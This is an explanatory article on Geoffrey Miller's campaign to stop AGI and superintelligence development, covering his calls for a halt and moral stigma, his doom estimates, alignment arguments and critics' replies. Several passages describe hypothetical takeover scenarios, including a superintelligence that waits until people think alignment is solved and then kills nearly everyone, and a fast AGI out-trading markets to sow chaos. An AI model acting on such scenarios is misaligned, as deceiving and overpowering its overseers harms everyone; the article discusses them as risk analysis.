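# Geoffrey Miller's campaign to halt the development of AGI and superintelligence

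## Who is Geoffrey Miller, and what has he asked for since 2023?

Geoffrey Miller is an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico who campaigns against the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Since 2023 he has argued in forum posts, podcast interviews and a speech to American conservatives that this work should stop everywhere, and that the public should treat those who do it as evil.

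Miller worked on AI long before he opposed it. He told Shapira in *Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*, a July 2025 interview for the podcast Doom Debates, that he went from Columbia to Stanford to study cognitive psychology and got into neural networks there through David Rumelhart, a leading researcher in the field. His first ten or twenty publications were about machine learning, including genetic algorithms, which are programs that solve a problem by copying, varying and selecting possible solutions. He worked on autonomous robots as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Sussex. He began to worry about machines that would make decisions and act in the world, and by about 1996 he had decided that this work was "not necessarily an ethical career track".

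He spent most of the next thirty years on human evolution, working on mate choice, intelligence, and the theory that much of human behaviour serves to advertise people's traits to others. His best-known book is *The Mating Mind*. Around 2015 he joined effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and its members' concern with threats to human survival brought him back to AI. Most of his writing on AI is on the movement's online forum and on LessWrong, a related site for people interested in rationality. His hands-on experience is with the neural networks of the 1990s. In 2025 he told Shapira that he didn't subscribe to any language model and mostly encountered AI in Google's answers to search questions.

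### Pauses, bans and kinds of AI

Miller defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive or behavioural task a smart human can do, well enough to compete economically. He includes manual work, since such a system could learn to control a human-shaped robot. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far more intelligent than all humans. He does not object to narrow AI, which does one kind of job. He likes Google Maps, and he is chief science adviser to Keeper, a start-up that uses narrow AI for matchmaking.

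Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people want. Researchers divide it into outer alignment, which is specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to pursue that goal. Miller's doubts about both contribute to his P(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. He put it at 50% in the July 2025 interview.

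A pause is a halt intended to end on a set date or when a condition is met. A ban is a legal prohibition with no set end, though some proposed bans also name conditions for lifting them. The two differ little in practice, since a pause could last three centuries and a ban with an easily met condition might end in a few years.

### The demands in order

By January 2023 Miller was asking whether public hostility could delay or stop AI research. For *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* he polled his Twitter followers. Of the 1,106 who gave an estimate, about 69% put the chance of a strong, organized backlash within twenty years above 20%. Only about 1% of his followers voted, and he warned against treating the result as representative.

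Early the same year, Miller commented on a piece by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, about what AI companies could do to help humanity through the century. Miller wrote that the best thing they could do was to shut down their AI research, "Maybe just for the next few centuries", until people understood the risks better and knew how to manage them. He doubted that regulation could achieve this and proposed moral stigma, which means treating an activity and everyone connected with it as evil so that others refuse to associate with them. Karnofsky replied that a reliable, worldwide halt would be worth considering, but that closing particular companies was a poor step towards it. He thought that if only the more cautious developers slowed down, the result would be worse than no progress at all.

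Miller has sometimes asked for less. On 20 March Miller (2023) recommended on Twitter an article by the journalist Sigal Samuel about slowing down "dangerous AI research", without mentioning closing anything. On Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, he again discussed a pause of centuries. A forum reader asked whether he really thought this was viable, and Miller conceded that it "may not be likely". He said his main goal had been to remind people that AI could be a "major evolutionary transition" comparable to the evolution of multicellular life. Such transitions normally take from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of years, and he wanted people to think on that scale while technology companies were thinking about quarterly profits. The proposed length was therefore partly a teaching device, which matters for interpreting his later figures.

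On 31 May 2023 Miller published *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. He predicted that public anger would cut off resources that AI developers need, and wrote that he took no position on whether this would be good or bad. Miller himself was hardly neutral, since he had recommended stigma to Karnofsky only months before, but a contest about probabilities gave him no reason to argue for a policy. When a LessWrong reader asked whether he was forecasting a backlash or encouraging one, he said he was forecasting it but would "probably end up arguing" that it was a good strategy for reducing the risk of extinction.

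On the EA Forum, he wrote more specifically that the challenge would be to keep the backlash peaceful, with stigma strong "enough to pause it for a few decades" but not so strong that anyone in the industry was injured. He was answering a pseudonymous commenter, havequick, who quoted the passage back at him and doubted that anyone could control a public backlash so precisely. The same reply refers to Marc Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" as just out, so the exchange dates from about early June 2023.

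A couple of months after the essay, Miller was recommending the backlash without reservation. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, he told Keller that cancel culture had mostly targeted the wrong people, including him, but that turning it on the AI industry "would be a pretty good idea". He also thought time was short, because he expected AI companies to have propaganda tools powerful enough to end honest public debate about AI within five or ten years.

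Miller's forum comments from around January 2024 are calmer and more precise about what should stop. He described a moratorium on AGI research that would still allow work on longevity, space colonization within reach of Earth, and geoengineering, none of which he thought needed AGI. He recommended "pausing, heavily regulating, and morally stigmatizing AI development" to a reader who had instead put his hopes in brain enhancement. He also welcomed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) shift from technical alignment research to policy and public outreach, reasoning that work on AI capabilities had to slow down if alignment work could not speed up.

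Miller gave his longest time span without AI in the July 2025 interview, telling Shapira it would be "really cool" if human civilization lasted another 10,000 years without it. He traced the idea to Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He said he would trust the judgement of descendants a hundred or a thousand years from now if they believed they had a good strategy for controlling and aligning ASI, but he called rushing into it today "absolutely foolish and reckless and frankly evil".

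Shapira raised the usual objection to a long wait, which is that if advanced AI could cure disease and ageing, a delay of decades would let billions of people die. Miller rejected the premise. He said that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and that anyone who wanted longer lives should put that money directly into longevity research. He added that an ASI would still have to run clinical trials on people, which take years. Much of the disagreement over a long halt depends on how much AI would speed up medical research. If Miller is right, waiting would do little harm. But if AI would shorten the research by decades, even a short halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he would have to show that the risk from AI outweighs them. Miller also told Shapira that he did not think AI had been a net benefit so far, which Shapira called a strong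 claim and disputed.

In early September 2025 Miller spoke at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington, a gathering of the American nationalist right. He called for shutting down all ASI development "globally, with extreme prejudice, right now". He wanted strict regulations and treaties, aggressive enforcement, and a worldwide campaign to ostracize anyone trying to build ASI, which he called "world-historically evil". He posted the speech on the EA Forum on 11 September.

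Since then Miller has made the same case against particular companies and promises. By late February 2026, he had written on LessWrong that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had gone from "probably well-intentioned" to "shamelessly evil". He argued that effective altruists had trusted OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that both had broken most of their safety commitments once they saw a chance to make billions of dollars. In March 2026 he returned to the medical argument in a forum post denying that ASI would magically cure all diseases.

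### Did he move from a pause to a ban?

Miller did not clearly move from seeking a pause in 2023 to seeking a ban in 2025, since the delays he mentioned got shorter as well as longer. He talked about centuries in early 2023, a few decades that June, and ten thousand years in July 2025, and at NatCon he named no period. He has said that he spoke of centuries partly to stretch people's sense of time. Thinking on such scales was not unusual among effective altruists. Two decades earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had calculated that, on utilitarian assumptions, a delay of more than ten million years could be worth accepting if it lowered the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point.

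Miller's target has narrowed. He told Karnofsky that companies should shut down their "AI research", without exceptions. By January 2024 he was asking for a moratorium on AGI research, and at NatCon he spoke of ASI. Some of this is only more careful wording, since he was already saying in the comments on his May 2023 essay that the benefits of narrow AI were much clearer than those of AGI. He is still imprecise at times. In the Doom Debates interview, he first hoped for ten millennia "without AI", then for millennia without ASI but with "very narrow AI". After the NatCon speech, he first called for stigmatizing everyone associated with AGI or ASI development, then agreed with a critic that people building self-driving cars should be left alone, and said that only those trying to build what he calls a "Sand God" deserved the stigma.

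His conditions for lifting the halt are less clear. In early 2023 he said research could resume once people understood the risks and how to manage them, and his May essay ended by speaking of delay until it was clearer whether alignment is possible and how to achieve it. In July 2025 he left the decision to later generations. These conditions all describe a pause, though a very long one. But in the same July interview he told Shapira he had a hunch, which he said he could not prove, that inner and outer alignment are both unsolvable in principle. If he is right, no generation could ever meet the condition, and his pause would amount to a permanent ban. He gave no condition for ending the halt at NatCon, but this is weak evidence that he had abandoned the idea of one, since he spoke for only fifteen minutes and was trying to alarm his audience.

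Miller used the word "evil" from the beginning. He told Karnofsky that if companies were racing towards something that could end the species, without credible safeguards, then they were evil and "maybe" people should say so. At NatCon he dropped the condition and described ASI developers as evil, traitors to their nation and apostates.

Miller has wanted a halt lasting generations since his campaign began. The strongest evidence that he later moved to a ban is the growing weight he has put on legal prohibition. In early 2023 he thought government regulation would probably fail to shut down AI research, though in the May 2023 essay he named a ban on AGI research as one of several agreements that public hostility might make possible. As late as July 2025 he called formal regulation and treaties "only a minor component" of what was needed. Two months later he demanded both, with aggressive enforcement,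 and used the phrase "global ban". Soon afterwards he still told LessWrong readers that law would not be enough without stigma.

### How his demand compares with others

The open letter of March 2023, the best-known call for a pause, was far more modest. Its signatories asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Some critics thought this worse than useless. Against Professional Philosophy's *Hinton & Me* (2023), a polemic for banning such experiments outright, compared it to American generals asking the Manhattan Project to pause for six months and then go on to bomb Hiroshima. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs. Miller, who has asked for a pause of a few centuries, is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to the letter's.

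He is nonetheless willing to sign milder texts than his own. In the July 2025 interview he confirmed his support for the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which includes no demand to halt AI development. He also said "I think I've signed all the statements about AI safety" that had come to him by email. He was speaking from memory, and in that remark he did not name the March letter or any other text.

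It also came too early to cover the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the public appeal that most resembles his position. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the wording, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized the appeal, and Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the initial signatories. Miller could accept both conditions without contradicting himself. The scientific one is close to what he told Karnofsky, and in the discussion of his Twitter poll he had already suggested that a movement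 might stigmatize AI research done without "any significant public buy-in or oversight". The statement leaves out his campaign against individuals, so people who would never shun an AI researcher can sign it.

Sloan's *Stop AI march* describes a protest march in San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. The organizers wanted the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. Under that condition no company would have to stop alone, which answers the worry Karnofsky had raised. Miller has not always asked for such guarantees. In the comments on *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, he wrote that American companies should unilaterally stop driving the arms race. The campaign group PauseAI seeks a global pause with no fixed end date, which is close to Miller's own aim, but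 that does not make him a member or a spokesman. In early 2024 he publicly offered his help to a different organization, MIRI.

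## Why does he expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe?

In July 2025 Miller told Shapira that his P(doom) was 50%, with wide margins of error. He said it depended heavily on how people reacted to AI. Sensible choices could lower it to 5% for this century, and very stupid ones could raise it to 80%. In his NatCon speech that September, he put it at "well over 50%".

He may have grown gloomier over the summer, or rounded up for an audience he wanted to alarm. But both figures can be right if they answer different questions. A P(doom) can cover every possible future, including those in which people never build ASI, or only the futures in which they do. Leaving aside disasters from weaker AI, the two are related like this:

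P(doom) = P(someone builds ASI) × P(doom if someone builds it)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone builds ASI and an 83% chance of doom if they do. The overall chance of doom is then 0.6 × 0.83, or about 50%. This split is an illustration, not Miller's own, but it fits what he said on each occasion. In July he was discussing whether society would respect the AI industry or stigmatize it, so his estimate included futures in which people stop. At NatCon he compared building ASI to Russian roulette and said that people were only arguing about whether the revolver held one round or five, which means a risk of 17% or 83% once somebody pulls the trigger. If the risk from building ASI stays at 83%, his low figure of 5% implies a 6% chance that anyone builds it, and his high figure of 80% implies a 96% chance. Most of his hope would then rest on people not building ASI. Shapira, whose own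 P(doom) is also 50%, said that most of his hope rested on this too.

Miller also told the NatCon audience that the more people know about AI, the higher their P(doom) generally is. When he posted the speech on the EA Forum, a commenter objected that large companies employ thousands of people who understand these systems well and keep building them. The commenter added that a few famous researchers who have become more worried get attention because worried people publicize them. Miller then narrowed the claim to people who know more about AI risks and AI safety. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, since many people study AI safety because they were already worried.

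### A race, and a very fast opponent

In the catastrophe he considers most likely, companies and governments believe they are in an arms race and push AI forward until they have AGI, and soon afterwards ASI, before anyone knows how to control it. He doesn't try to predict the rest in detail, because people cannot foresee everything a much smarter system might do. He told Shapira he was willing to defer to work such as *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

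Many people who expect doom think an AI will become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, a process they call "foom". Shapira thinks this is very likely, and Miller thinks it is possible. Miller doesn't picture a program editing its own code, because engineers train today's models rather than writing them line by line. He would expect an ASI to invent better computing infrastructure, find better training data or develop a new architecture. He also thinks an ASI could wreck civilization without improving itself.

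An AI might be able to defeat people through speed alone. In a 2023 podcast interview with Greenberg, *Is evolutionary psychology just a bunch of "just so" stories?*, Miller imagined an AGI about as capable as a smart human but orders of magnitude faster. He compared it to a superhero who always beats an equally strong martial artist by moving a thousand times faster. He said such a system could out-trade any hedge fund and use the money to cause social chaos, even without a robot body. Greenberg added that it could also make endless copies of itself. All this explains how an AI could win a conflict with people, but it assumes there would be one.

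In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) opens his case against AI doom with the scenario that Miller defers to. He quotes the ending in which a superintelligence waits until people think they have solved alignment, cures most diseases, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker was answering Scott Alexander, the blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, not Miller. Two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker had called most such scenarios "preposterous".

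Pinker's objections still apply to Miller. In an older passage, quoted in the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he attributes despots' hunger for power to natural selection in one species of primate and denies that it is an inevitable feature of intelligence. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a parody in Rand's voice, highlights two more points from the November exchange, that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir, and that numerical odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points". According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, but both oppose a ban, so neither would support Miller's main demand.

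Miller has known Pinker for about 35 years and calls him a mentor, but he told Shapira that Pinker was "woefully misguided about AI risk" and probably hadn't read much of the literature. After the November essay, that explanation seems too simple. The remark about decimal points is a fair criticism of Miller's 50% figure, for which he gave no calculation, though it applies equally to anyone who is confident that the risk is tiny. The point about power weakens Miller's case less, because it applies to scenarios in which an ASI is ambitious by nature, and he worries mostly about the goals that people would train into one.

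### Whose values?

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Miller argued that people are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, so it would be very hard to align an AI with "humans in general". He said the question was probably naive and put the chance that others had already considered it exhaustively at 70% or more. A year later, he told Greenberg of his growing concern that the whole idea of alignment was "fundamentally misconceived and basically impossible".

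His main example was religion. He estimated that 80% of humanity is religious and that 80 or 90% of AI researchers are atheists. He argued that Muslims would want an AI fully aligned with Islam, that evangelical Christians would want one fully aligned with Christian doctrine, and that a vaguely spiritual compromise would satisfy neither group. He also rejects Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

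Greenberg suggested that they were conflating two problems, getting an AI to reflect people's values and stopping it from ending civilization. This is a good objection, because Christians and Muslims disagree about a great deal but hardly any of them want everyone dead, and an AI could fail to fully satisfy anyone and still leave everyone alive. Miller himself told Shapira that political and economic institutions embody centuries of wisdom about managing such conflicts. His argument that disagreement could lead to extinction therefore depends on there being people whose values favor extinction, and he thinks there are many of them.

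He listed antinatalists who believe that all life is suffering, doomsday cults, religious militants who think unbelievers deserve to die, and environmentalists who see humanity as a cancer on the Earth. He said tens of millions of people hold that last view, though he cited no survey. He argued that open-source AGI would give any terrorist access to the technology. He told Greenberg that even a well-meaning laboratory would offer little protection, because governments, terrorists or extremists could bribe or blackmail whoever controlled the system.

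Shapira expects the first laboratory that builds an ASI to lose control of it before any fanatic can use it. His objection points to a conflict in Miller's case, because a zealot can aim an ASI only if alignment works well enough to instil a creed, and Miller doubts that alignment can work. Miller answered that values might survive in distorted form, as "ghosts" of the politics and religion that went into the training. He also imagined Californian developers instilling their own half-consistent liberal values, and an ASI making these more consistent until they implied that humanity should end, but he admitted that this was "a very vague concern". His arguments are more consistent as alternatives, in which either alignment fails and nobody controls the ASI, or it succeeds and the wrong people might control it.

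### Genes and brains

Miller's hunch that inner and outer alignment are both unsolvable in principle goes further than any of this. He told Shapira that he didn't think either was even a well-formed problem. Two years earlier, in the forum post *Biomimetic alignment*, he had written that he found the two terms so vague that he couldn't tell which one matched which part of his own argument. It would be unwise to put much weight on the hunch. Shapira has the opposite one, that both problems are solvable but will take more than two decades. He compared the AI companies' schedules to demanding a solution to P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, within two years.

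Miller expects an ASI to be bad at working out alignment for itself, which some people hope it could do. It would have to run experiments on whole societies, for instance by making one group of capitalists try communism, to learn which institutions help people live together. He thinks it would be reckless to give a machine that power.

His best-developed argument that alignment is difficult comes from his own field, and he made it in *Biomimetic alignment* in May 2023. An animal's genes build a brain that is far quicker and more perceptive than they are, much as humans might build an ASI. The genes persist only if that brain behaves in ways that spread them. Biologists find it useful to talk as if genes had goals, because natural selection preserves the ones whose effects help them to spread.

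Miller asks the reader to picture an animal about 540 million years ago, when complex brains were first evolving. It can learn, so it gets better at obtaining whatever its brain treats as a reward and avoiding whatever its brain treats as a punishment. Its genes must determine in advance which sights and sensations count as good or bad, because nothing in its environment is inherently a reward. If the genes make swimming towards large animals with sharp teeth rewarding, the animal gets steadily better at it until a predator eats it. If they mark the features of a fertile mate as bad, it never breeds. In both cases the learning works perfectly, and the animal's line dies out because it learned to pursue or avoid the wrong things.

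David Ackley and Michael Littman had simulated this process in 1991. Each simulated creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that evaluated its situation. The creature's genes fixed the evaluation network for life, and that network's evaluations trained the action network. Miller explains that the evaluations were mostly terrible in the first generations, so the creatures learned to run at predators and bump into obstacles. Selection took many generations to produce good evaluations, but after that the creatures learned sensible behaviour very quickly.

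Miller argues that evolution produced animals' reward systems through quadrillions of failures over hundreds of millions of years. Living animals look well aligned with their genes because the failures left no descendants. He concludes that people should be very cautious about their chances of aligning AI in the first few attempts. He also points out that animals have many separate drives, such as hunger, fear and lust, rather than one master goal, so he doubts that any single formula could align an AI.

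A commenter who works on reward systems for aligned AI replied that this was no evidence either way, because evolution solves every problem by a huge amount of trial and error, whether a human engineer would find it easy or hard. Flight, for example, took natural selection millions of years and engineers decades. The objection defeats Miller's later argument to Shapira that, because genes needed tens of millions of years, there was no reason to expect ASI alignment to take only a few. It doesn't refute other parts of the analogy. A capable learner with a slightly wrong reward becomes good at the wrong thing, and the commenter agreed that there may be no shortcut to the right reward. Evolution could also continue after its failures because other animals survived, whereas a failure with ASI might leave nobody to try again.

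### If the machines obey

Miller expects lasting harm even from an ASI that its makers can control. In 2023 he told Keller that mass unemployment would cause a mass loss of self-esteem, meaning and even attraction between couples, and would make the upheavals of the late 1960s look trivial. People who had been proud of their intelligence and creativity might come to value themselves only for physical work, which he called the mindset of a medieval serf. AGI as he defines it includes robots that do manual labour, so it would take away that source of self-worth too.

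By July 2025 he was putting more weight on independence. He told Shapira that families who earn their own living do not depend entirely on the state or any other powerful body. If AI companies and governments came to control everyone's food and housing, the need for so many people would sooner or later come into question. The system in charge might find cheaper ways to produce the same amount of welfare, so unemployment could itself lead to extinction.

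Miller has described a world of dependent humans as perhaps the best outcome anyone can realistically hope for. He first thought seriously about superintelligence in the 1990s, when he read Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines run everything and trillions of people live happily as what Miller calls "fun little pets". He evidently fears depending on machines that nobody has shown to be benevolent, rather than dependence itself.

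### What would a delay cost?

Miller doesn't think people need ASI badly enough to justify a large risk. He told Shapira that he agreed with Pinker that life is very good for most people, and said the other threats to human survival are manageable. Shapira agreed that staking everything on ASI would be indefensible, but he found it harder to answer people who want just one more month or year of progress, given how much each past year had brought.

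In the same interview, Miller said that AI had solved no significant problem of civilization, and mentioned nuclear war, engineered pandemics and demographic collapse. Shapira pointed out that OpenAI was earning $14 billion a year, some of it from him and his business, because its products were useful. Miller said people were paying for "an exciting new toy". Shapira added that many researchers said AI saved them a lot of time. Miller conceded that it might help with certain kinds of research, but he thought that great powers fought over opposed interests, which no language model could resolve. He does want narrow AI for medicine. He told Greenberg that it could give about 80% of the benefits of AGI for perhaps less than 1% of the risk, though he didn't explain either number.

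A cure for ageing is the benefit that matters most to the argument. Miller had already pointed to the length of clinical trials. In his March 2026 post, *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, he added that language models had learned from billions of examples of real text, while no comparable collection of data exists on the chemistry of human bodies. He guessed that science has 0.01% of the data it would need. Feedback is also slow, because the side effects of a treatment for ageing might take decades to appear, whereas anyone can judge a chatbot's answer in seconds.

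One reader replied that an ASI could produce its own data through trillions of experiments on tissue and short-lived animals, and might simulate a body from its atoms up. Miller answered that biology has no first principles from which to run such a simulation, and that the first several thousand patients to receive cancer-killing nanobots would die "in surprising and gruesome ways". Another reader agreed with Miller, writing that curing death is so much harder than winning a mathematics olympiad that success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The hardest reply for Miller to answer came from a reader who accepted that slow experiments might hold an ASI back, but still expected results within a decade and sooner than human researchers could get them. Miller's two problems imply that an ASI would need time, but it might still need less than people do.

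Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, published a fuller version of the case against waiting, though the writer wants AI development to go much more slowly. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The writer argued that anyone who thinks medicine might cure cancer by 2200 should also expect a good chance of a cure within years of AI becoming able to do human researchers' work.

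A rough calculation, not Miller's, shows how much depends on this. About 150,000 people die each day, or 55 million a year. Suppose that ASI would immediately end all those deaths, and that a halt would remove a 50% risk of ASI killing the roughly eight billion people now alive. The halt would then save four billion lives on average, and it could last about 73 years before as many people had died for lack of ASI. If the risk were only 5%, it could last about seven years. Miller would wait for centuries, so on the most hopeful view of ASI he has to count people not yet born to justify the wait. He would hardly need to if he is right about medicine, but he does count them. He told Shapira that extinction in 2200 would be just as bad as extinction within ten years.

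His willingness to let wiser descendants build an ASI is harder to reconcile with his hunch about alignment, since if the hunch is right, they could never do it safely. Shapira can consistently ask for more time because he thinks there is a solution to find. Miller could reply that it is only a hunch, and that waiting lets later generations find out whether he was wrong. He said that alignment might take ten years or ten thousand "if" it was solvable. But when Shapira suggested that eventually handing over to a good AI was the way to go, Miller answered "Yeah, maybe", and said that he wanted his biological descendants to flourish for a very long time.

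## How is moral stigma supposed to stop AI development, and is it working?

In his May 2023 contest essay, Miller began by arguing that AGI's arrival depends both on how hard it is to build and on how much talent, money and hardware go into it. He thought many experts focused on the difficulty and assumed the resources would keep growing. If public hatred could cut off those resources, he argued, forecasters should also consider how likely a backlash was before 2043. He called the likelihood "fairly high" but gave no number.

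### From fear to shame

According to Miller, people are ready to turn against AI because two centuries of fiction, from *Frankenstein* to *Black Mirror*, have taught them to fear it. He expected narrow AI to connect that fear to real products through unemployment, sex and violence.

Miller thought language models would put lawyers, accountants and software engineers out of work before robots replaced manual workers. These professionals are educated and politically active, and without jobs they would have plenty of time to organize. He guessed that this would take between five and twenty years. He also expected disgust at deepfake pornography and sex robots to grow until the public saw AI researchers as "breeders and traders of digital sex slaves". He predicted that terrorists and stalkers would hack cars or drones, and that people would notice that AI lets an attacker kill from far away.

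A LessWrong reader replied that the argument about sex would also have predicted bans on the internet and video games. The reply is fair, since many people found internet pornography disgusting and kept using the internet. Unemployment looks like the stronger trigger, because nobody can avoid it by ignoring a product.

In Miller's account, outrage leads to shame so severe that parents disown children who work in AI, spouses divorce them and landlords won't rent to them. He adds that moral disgust works like contagion, so anyone who deals with a tainted person becomes tainted too. This is how he thinks public outrage would leave AI companies short of what they need. He calls these needs chokepoints and names talent, funding, suppliers and law.

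### What happens to an investor

In Miller's account of how stigma would cut off funding, the public would come to see DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as evil, and this would taint Google as its owner. Funds that screen companies on environmental, social and governance grounds would sell their Google shares. So would family offices, which manage rich people's fortunes for their grandchildren and therefore have a reason to care about extinction. As the share price fell, other investors would panic and sell, and hedge funds would bet on a further fall. Google's managers would then have to close or sell DeepMind, or the price would keep falling until new owners bought the company and got rid of the laboratory themselves.

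The weak point is that a low share price does not by itself take money away from a company. A business with large profits can fund research from its revenue, and it needs investors only when it wants new capital. Miller foresaw that some people would buy the cheap shares, and answered that they might face huge losses if the stigma lasted. But cheap shares in a profitable company would be a good purchase if customers kept paying, so the whole sequence depends on customers leaving.

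Miller puts his hopes in pressure from people who know AGI developers personally, rather than in boycotts. When a reader of his NatCon speech proposed boycotting every company that funds AGI research, Miller answered that hundreds of millions of people would not suddenly switch from Gmail or Windows, though he allowed that boycotts might be a useful extra. The reader thought Miller had his priorities backwards, because developers could keep a circle of friends who love technology, while a collapse in revenue would end the race overnight.

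Miller assumes suppliers would behave much like investors. Chipmakers, cloud providers, banks, law firms, caterers and janitors would all refuse AI companies' business to protect their own reputations.

Miller argued that AI researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to being admired and could earn good money in gaming or cybersecurity. In a 2025 forum comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, he added that after months of ostracism and despair, they could redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers and joining the fight against ASI. One reader who already supported the stigma, and had protested outside AI companies, asked him for a guide to holding a firm moral line with friends in the industry without immediately losing all of them. Since even a willing supporter wanted instructions, shunning seems harder to organize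 than Miller's talk of instinct implies.

### Why he puts stigma before law

Miller thinks a law against AGI would fail without public disgust behind it, because governments would struggle to agree on it and developers would evade it. With enough disgust, he thinks, international agreements would become feasible and ordinary people would help enforce them by watching their relatives, colleagues and neighbors and reporting anyone building AGI, as they might report a human trafficker. He thinks prosecutors might not need new laws, since they could charge developers with reckless endangerment. In 2025 he added that stigma could work quickly, whereas voters would have to wait for the next election and AI companies would spend heavily on lobbying in the meantime.

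Informants have to recognize AGI development when they see it, though, and people living near a large data center can't tell whether its computers are training an AGI or storing photographs. A commenter on the essay made the related point that AI research is easier to do in private than nuclear or genetic research, which needs controlled materials, human subjects or special laboratories. Miller's enforcement plan would work best with employees as informants, because they know what their company is training, but they also have the most money to lose by reporting it.

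### The precedents

Miller wrote that bans on chemical weapons were fairly easy to develop once the public had seen what mustard gas did in the First World War. This example supports him less than he suggests, because he needs a stigma that stops people from building something. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, but governments went on developing and storing them for decades, and German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s.

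Human cloning, his other main example, fits better, because the stigma of the 1990s discouraged the work itself. But there was little demand for clones. A LessWrong reader pointed out that the gains from cloning were uncertain and distant, whereas an AI company profits as soon as its system understands text a bit better. The rest of the economy also needs the same computers, so a ban is harder to confine to AI.

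Miller says activists radically slowed behavior genetics, intelligence research and his own field, evolutionary psychology, by deterring students, choking off government grants and keeping the work out of leading journals. When readers brought up the benefits of AGI, he answered that these fields had also offered huge benefits before their opponents crushed them. But those fields depended on universities, grants and journals, and a company with paying customers can do without them. He also observed that the researchers who stayed were unusually disagreeable and thick-skinned. If the same happened in AI, stigma would first drive out the people who care most about others' opinions, perhaps including many of the cautious ones.

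A commenter suggested nuclear power to Miller, and it is probably a better comparison than any of these. It was commercially valuable, and Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) counts it as a technology that public protest helped to slow. As the commenter noted, nuclear scientists never became outcasts, so opposition can slow a useful technology without the ostracism that Miller thinks essential. Nuclear power was easier to give up because utilities could burn coal and gas instead. If Miller is right that narrow AI could provide most of the benefits of AGI, AGI might be easy to give up too. However, the slowdown didn't last everywhere, and interest in nuclear power has revived partly because AI needs so much electricity.

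### Keeping the backlash peaceful

In the essay, Miller ruled out a "violent Butlerian Jihad", a reference to the war against thinking machines in *Dune*. His reason was mostly tactical, since activists who use violence lose their moral superiority. He added, without giving evidence, that a lot of activist violence is really the work of interests that want to discredit the activists.

Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man traveled from Texas to San Francisco and allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The authorities found a manifesto that warned of human extinction by AI and threatened murder. One attack is weak evidence about the millions of people who dislike AI. But Miller wants the public to believe that particular people are recklessly endangering everyone's children, and to do nothing worse than shun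 them. The attack is what he feared when he wrote of "just the right amount" of stigma, and his method gives him no way to measure the amount.

### Wrong target, wrong time

Another LessWrong reader predicted that any backlash would be too weak and badly aimed to matter much, because narrow AI would provoke most of the anger while most of the danger lies elsewhere. Legislators angry about deepfakes could ban them and leave AGI research alone. Miller's theory works only if disgust with unpopular AI products spreads to the laboratories developing AGI, and he also wants it to spare the makers of self-driving cars.

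Timing may be a worse problem. Miller wrote that job losses will grow as AI gets closer to AGI, so his strongest trigger for a backlash will reach full strength only when little time is left to act. A commenter on the EA Forum feared that there would be too little time between the public recognizing the threat and AI being able to replace everyone. Miller admitted he was very uncertain whether a backlash could slow AI at all. He called it an open question whether anyone could organize instincts for ostracism across billions of people, though he thought a few million committed and influential people might be enough.

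Miller's Twitter poll does little to settle this. It drew 1,203 votes, including 97 from people who gave no estimate. Of the rest, 69% put the chance of a strong backlash above 20%, far more than he had expected. But that group could include people who thought a backlash unlikely, such as anyone who put the chance at one in four. He described his followers as mostly male, college-educated and "somewhat ornery". The poll shows that many of the followers who chose to vote thought a backlash was possible, but not how likely one was, and he didn't ask whether one would slow AI. In another of his polls, with 731 votes, attitudes towards AI researchers were mixed but slightly positive overall.

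### The evidence from 2026

Public hostility has grown a great deal since then. Communities in ten states voted on 41 local data center measures on 3 November 2026, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there banned data centers outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts. In a university poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

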